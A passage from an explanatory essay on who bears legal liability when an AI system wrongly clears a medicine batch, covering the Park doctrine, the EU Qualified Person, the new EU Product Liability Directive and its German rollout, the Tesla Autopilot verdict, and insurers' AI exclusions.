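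US criminal law is stricter than the graded account. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. Under the same statute, which also covers drugs, executives who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty of a minor offence even if they didn't know about it, unless they were powerless to prevent it. This gives executives a strong reason to find out what their AI systems are doing, but they could also be convicted when they had good grounds for thinking that all was well.

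In the EU, the Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer made and checked each batch according to the law and the medicine's licence. This expert must have qualifications set by law and can refuse to certify a batch. EU guidelines let the Qualified Person rely on other people's work within a sound quality system, but the certification remains personal. The arrangement could create a moral crumple zone if a plant gave its Qualified Person only AI summaries. The guidelines offer some protection by placing ultimate responsibility for the medicine on the company that holds its licence.

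The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, explain that the directive now counts software, including AI, as a product. It also covers defects that arise after the sale while the manufacturer still controls the product, such as those caused by a failure to provide a security update.

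The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, also the deadline for countries to write it into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and 12 others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. In a country that misses the deadline, patients will generally have to rely on the old national rules, because a directive doesn't bind private companies by itself. Older software may also come under the new rules, because a substantial update can bring a product within them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

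A patient might therefore be able to claim against the release system's developer as well as the drug's manufacturer, but this is uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that under the German bill, a component's maker can be liable if it agreed to the component's use in the final product. Release software never becomes part of a tablet, so the patient would probably have to argue that the software was itself a defective product and caused the illness. Certain medicines also remain under Germany's separate Medicinal Products Act, which already makes drug companies liable without proof of fault.

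The new rules on evidence may matter more than the wider definition of a product, because an injured patient has little chance of working out why an AI system cleared a batch. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. German courts will be able to order software suppliers to hand over evidence even when nobody is suing them, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a defendant refuses an order to hand over evidence, the court presumes a defect.

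The directive lets countries keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps it, Finland does not, and Hungary limits it for medicines. The defence should not help the careful plant described above, because existing tests could have found the impurity if the laboratory had picked different tablets. So even if everyone acted reasonably, the plant would still have to pay, which is the right outcome under the graded account.

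### Court cases and insurance

Courts have decided very few cases about harm done by AI agents. The most useful recent verdict concerns a less autonomous system, Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Florida looked down for his dropped phone, and the car hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

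The driver had the authority, the knowledge and the power to brake, so he also bears a great deal of blame on the graded account. But the jury did not accept that his inattention excused the company that designed and promoted the system. One jury's view of one crash doesn't establish how a court would treat a system that nobody was supposed to supervise.

Insurers are divided about covering AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, has let them exclude claims that arise from generative AI, including under product liability policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the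 start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London.

An insurance exclusion could leave a drug plant without cover for a batch it released on a language model's advice, so the plant should read its policy before it changes the system's role. If the manufacturer then could not pay, harmed patients might get nothing. Germany's federation of consumer organisations has suggested a compensation fund, not financed by the state, if future incidents show a need for one, according to the German parliament's summary of an April hearing, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

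Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They usually rely on claims being mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers can cover the few who have an accident. Plants that share a release system also share its flaws, so they could all claim at once.
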